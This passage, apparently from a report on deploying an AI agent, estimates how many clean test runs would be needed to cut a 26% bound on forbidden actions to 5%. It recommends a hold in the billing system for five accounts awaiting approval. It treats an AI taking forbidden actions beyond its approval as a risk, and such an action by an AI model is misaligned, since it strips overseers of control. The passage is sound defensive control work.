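To bring that 26% down to 5%, the company would have to test 59 receivers and see no forbidden actions, and most companies can't spare that many people. A hold in the billing system is therefore a better safeguard for the five accounts awaiting approval than another round of testing. The stop-point runs need no people, so the company can repeat them whenever it changes the model, the harness or the report's format.
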